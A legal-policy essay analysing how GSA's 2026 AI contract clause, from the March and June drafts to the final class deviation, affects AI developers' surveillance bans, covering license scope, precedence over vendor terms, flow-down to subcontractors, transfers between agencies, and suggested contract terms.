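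GSA defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA. State and local governments can buy information technology this way, so a city police department that ordered a model from a GSA schedule might have received the same broad license as a federal agency.

The draft also made violations harder to detect. Under its required "eyes off" procedures, a vendor's staff could review government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the vendor had to log each review and let the government see the log. A vendor could have argued that a suspected violation of its policy was an incident, but the draft's reporting rules took their definition of "incident" from a federal information security law that is mainly about threats to data and computer systems.

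The draft still allowed an agency and a vendor to revise the license in an individual order, so a health agency could have accepted a surveillance ban if a vendor asked for one. But the vendor would have had to get each agency to agree separately.

### The narrower license in June

GSA revised the clause on June 17. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the license remained irrevocable, but GSA replaced "any lawful Government purpose" with the "specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. Venable's list of the rights under the new license omits the March rule against refusals, which suggests that GSA removed it.

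Under such a license, the description of the work can act as a use restriction. If a health agency licenses a model to sort benefit applications, the license does not cover using the model to track protesters. But the agency writes the description and can make it as broad as "data analysis". A developer that objects to surveillance would do better to exclude it explicitly than to rely on the agency to describe the work narrowly.

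The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked GSA to delete the word "irrevocable". It feared that the word would prevent a vendor from suspending a customer for breach or misuse. It also pointed out that a contractor can't promise the government permanent access to another company's model when that company could end the contractor's license.

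Vendors were also unsure how much they could monitor. The June draft required automated processing "without human content review" and controls to keep the vendor's staff from viewing government data during normal operations. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked whether this prohibited human review for safety or abuse moderation. If it did, a vendor could still have run a classifier, but its staff could not have read flagged requests to check whether the classifier was right.

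### What the final clause leaves of a vendor's restrictions

At the end of September, GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a change to its regulations that remains in force as policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts a formal rule. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately, before it took effect on October 19, and could choose to add it to existing contracts. The clause applies to GSA's contracts, so it doesn't change the agreements the Department of War negotiated itself.

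According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA's AI clause takes precedence over any conflicting vendor policy, terms of service, click-through terms or other commercial agreement. A surveillance ban in any of these documents therefore applies only if it doesn't conflict with the clause.

The clause's rank among the contract documents doesn't settle this. Rank normally matters only when two terms are inconsistent, and courts first try to read a contract so that every term has some effect. In June, GSA had placed the clause in the highest-ranking part of the contract, well above the vendor's license, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement thought this would make it override all commercial terms.

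One test for a conflict is whether an agency can obey the vendor's restriction and still exercise every right the clause gives it. A surveillance ban would have failed this test under the March license, which gave the agency a right to every lawful use. Under a license like the one in June, the ban would fail only if the order itself called for surveillance. Requirements about data security, testing and notices don't conflict with a surveillance ban. Nothing reported about the final clause suggests that GSA restored the March license, so a ban on a use that the clause doesn't address probably still holds. This is an inference from how courts usually read contracts, and the clause is too new for a court or appeals board to have ruled on it.

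The terms a vendor needs to enforce the ban are more vulnerable. According to Will, companies providing hosting, security, support and similar services may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Looking for a stolen password probably qualifies as security, but it is harder to argue that looking for evidence of the customer's own policy violations is part of performing the contract.

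The final clause also defines "government usage context" as records that result from the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works or what its priorities are. A log showing that an agency had looked up the movements of 10,000 residents would fit this definition. In the earlier drafts, GSA treated data that revealed such context as the government's own. The vendor may therefore hold good evidence of a breach but have little right to examine it or show it to anyone else.

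### Notices, suspension and flow-down

A vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that reduces safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases bias, or makes the model less accurate or capable. This could help an agency that relies on a model's refusals to keep its own staff within the rules. But the vendor doesn't need the agency's approval to make the change, and the people a guardrail protects don't receive the notice. If the agency itself asked the vendor to remove a surveillance filter, it would learn nothing new from the notice.

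The government may suspend its use of a model "at any time". GSA's June version allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem, but the final version has no such limit. An agency could use this right to halt a program its own lawyers considered unlawful, or threaten to stop using a model that refuses too many requests. The vendor generally can't suspend service over a suspected violation, so the agency has much more leverage in a dispute.

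The government also has a broad right to test models, including for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that people could interpret this phrase very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that the final clause is much better than the drafts but still leaves officials some room to coerce a vendor. For instance, an official might call a refusal to monitor a political group ideological. GSA reduced this risk by removing most references to "unbiased AI principles", which Tillipman called technically and contractually unworkable.

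The flow-down rules require the main contractor to impose the clause on certain subcontractors. The June draft assigned duties by role, and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that these duties would have reached model developers with no part in the government contract. The final clause instead covers subcontractors that handle government data and help design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. It would probably not cover a company that only publishes weights, which a contractor then runs on its own servers.

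This system passes the government's requirements down to the developer. The developer's use restrictions have to go up through the contractor to reach the agency, and the flow-down rules don't require anyone to pass them on. A developer that accepts the clause as a subcontractor also agrees that the clause overrides conflicting terms.

A small contractor could have obligations to the government and to its AI developer that it can't reconcile. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI from a developer whose click-through terms it can't negotiate. The final clause helps by holding contractors to "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors, but the company may still be unable to give the government everything the clause requires.

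### When another agency wants the model

Suppose a health agency buys access to a model under terms that forbid mass surveillance, and a border agency later wants to use the model to monitor people. A federal contract is normally with the United States, acting through an agency, so the border agency would have trouble arguing that the terms don't apply to it. If the two agencies were separate companies, the second would not be a party to the contract.

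The license can still limit permission to a single agency. A developer is in the strongest position if the license names the health agency as the only user and also forbids surveillance. The border agency then has either no permission or permission that comes with the ban. If the license allows use by "the Government" and the ban appears only in the health agency's order, the border agency has a better argument that the ban doesn't apply.

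The table shows how the answer changes with the route, assuming that the surveillance ban is in the developer's standard terms and that those terms became part of the first contract.

| Route | Who must obey the ban | Which document contains it | Would the developer know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agency orders from the same schedule | The second agency | The schedule contract, through the agency's own order | Yes, if it sells directly. A reseller may not report the order |
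| One agency buys for another | The buying agency, and probably the agency that uses the model | The contract or order | Usually, if the order names the user |
| Access through a contractor's platform | The contractor. The agency must obey only if its own contract includes the ban | The developer's contract with the contractor, and perhaps the agency's contract | Only if the contractor reports it or the developer can see the accounts |
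| A copy moves to another network | The first agency, and probably the second | The original license | Probably not, unless someone must give notice |
| Only the outputs move | The first agency, if its terms cover sharing. Probably nobody at the second | The first agency's contract | Probably not |

The answer for a schedule order rests on the settled rule that an order incorporates the terms of its underlying contract. The answers marked "probably" in the table are inferences from general contract principles.

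### Orders from a schedule and purchases for another agency

An order from the same schedule is the easiest route for a vendor to control. The border agency places its own order, so the vendor's terms apply to it directly. Any extra restrictions or exceptions in the health agency's order do not carry over to the border agency. The vendor learns that it has a new customer, but not necessarily how that customer plans to use the model.

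The border agency may not be the first to interpret the ban. In *Sharp Electronics v. McHugh* (2013), the Federal Circuit held that only GSA's contracting officer, not the ordering agency's, can decide a dispute that requires interpreting the schedule contract itself. The court relied on FAR ordering rules, and LexBlog (2025) reports that GSA has since moved those rules into its own regulations. If the same division of authority still applies, a developer has a reason to put its surveillance ban in the schedule contract, because an official outside the agency accused of surveillance would then interpret it first.

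An agency can also ask another agency to buy for it. The two sign an agreement setting out who pays and who manages the contract, but the vendor isn't a party to that agreement. If the health agency uses its own contract to buy a model for the border agency, the ban is in a document that the border agency's analysts may never see, so they could break it without knowing it exists.

The United States has still made the promise, so the government could not easily escape it by pointing to its internal arrangements. The vendor can improve its position by requiring each order to identify the agency that will use the model and to attach the restrictions. An order for classified work might not identify that agency, and then the vendor would know only which agency placed the order.

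### Platforms and copied models

Another agency can gain access to a model without a new sale. For example, the health agency might use the model through a data company such as Palantir, which could then give the border agency accounts on the same system. The developer's contract requires the data company to obey the surveillance ban, but the agencies have agreed only to the terms of their own contracts with the data company.

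If those contracts leave out the ban, the developer's claim is against the data company for failing to pass it on. If they include it, the developer usually has to rely on the data company to bring a claim against the government. The developer may learn about the new accounts if it hosts the model and can see which agency each request comes from. If the model runs inside a closed system, as Claude Gov does, the developer depends on the data company to tell it about them.

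An administrator can copy the weights to another agency's servers without a new account or order, so the developer's records stay the same. If the license covers only the health agency's network, the new copy exceeds the license, but the vendor may not know about it, as in the 4DD dispute.

Some federal software clauses already cover transfers between agencies. One optional FAR clause, 52.227-19, allows the government to use commercial software at any installation to which it transfers the computer. For privately funded noncommercial software, the Department of War's standard clause lets one agency transfer a program to another without the vendor's consent if the first agency destroys its copies and notifies the vendor. That clause's limits still apply to the transferred program.

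That second arrangement would suit AI models well. The government could move a model when it needed to, but the developer would learn where the model had gone, and the original restrictions would still apply. As written, though, the clause limits things like copying and disclosure and doesn't forbid particular uses, so a developer would have to add the surveillance ban to the terms that transfer with the copy.

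### Outputs without the model

The border agency may not need the model if the health agency can send it the outputs. In both of GSA's drafts, the government owned the outputs. The developer could forbid the health agency to share them for surveillance, but the border agency wouldn't accept the license just by receiving them.

Whether a transfer breaks the ban can depend on whether the surveillance happens before or after it. If the health agency uses the model to infer where each resident sleeps and sends the border agency the list, the health agency has probably broken the ban. But suppose it uses the model to clean up an address database for a vaccination campaign, and the border agency later matches those addresses to phone locations with its own software. The health agency's use was allowed and the border agency never used the model, so unless the contract restricted sharing, possibly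 neither agency broke it.

Statutes do more than licenses to control transfers between agencies. The Privacy Act generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records without consent, even to another agency, but it has exceptions for certain law enforcement requests and for "routine uses" the agency has publicly announced. It also requires written agreements for some programs that compare federal databases. These rules depend on the records and the purpose of the disclosure, so they apply whichever AI model or other software the agency used. If an exception allows the transfer, the developer's ban on surveillance is unlikely to stop the receiving agency.

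### Terms that would help a restriction survive

A developer can address several of these routes when it drafts the contract. The simplest precaution is to name the agencies, offices and networks that may use the model. Such a term is easier to check than a ban on surveillance, as is OpenAI's announced exclusion of the department's intelligence agencies. A transfer to an unlisted agency would also breach the term before that agency had misused the model.

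A developer that sells through a contractor needs a flow-down clause to pass its own restrictions on to the agencies. In that clause, the contractor would promise to put the surveillance ban in every agency's contract, send the developer a copy of that language, and pursue a violation if the developer asks.

The contract could also require the developer's consent before the government moves the model to another agency. The developer could then refuse the border agency without affecting the health agency's access. The government is more likely to accept a duty to give notice, because it already accepts one for some noncommercial software. With only notice, the developer would have less control but would at least know which agency to question.

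Audit rights are the hardest to design. If a vendor audits an agency's compliance, GSA's standard commercial clause makes the vendor pay for the audit. Such terms were developed to find unpaid licenses, so an auditor might count users or copies. An auditor looking for surveillance would have to examine prompts and results, which the government has strong reasons to keep from a vendor. The two sides could instead appoint someone the government already trusts with the material, such as the agency's inspector general, to report only whether the agency broke the ban. This would protect secrets better than an audit by the developer, but the developer would have to accept a government employee's interpretation of its restriction.

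When an agency buys through GSA, all of these terms have to be consistent with GSA's clause. A list of permitted users probably is. An audit term that lets the vendor's staff read prompts might conflict with the limits on access to government data, in which case it would have no effect.

### Why the government resists separate limits for each vendor

Separate limits are hard for agency staff to track, especially on a platform that offers models from several developers. If the platform automatically sends each request to the cheapest or most capable model, the rules that apply could change in the middle of a task.

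The government also wants to share tools and information between agencies. If every transfer needed the developer's consent, a health agency might have to wait for the developer's lawyers to approve before it could lend a model to an emergency agency during a disaster. Even notifying the developer of a transfer could reveal a secret program. And an agency that has built a system around one model can't replace it quickly, so it has reason to worry about any term that might cut off its access.

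These concerns apply more to some restrictions than to others. A developer's right to suspend service or read prompts could disrupt an operation or expose classified information. A fixed ban in the original contract does neither, and an agency that objects to the ban can decline the contract. The government could also avoid conflicting definitions by writing a standard surveillance restriction for all its AI contracts, so agencies would have only one rule to learn. GSA has already imposed uniform terms on many AI vendors, but so far mainly to protect the government's data and its access to the models.
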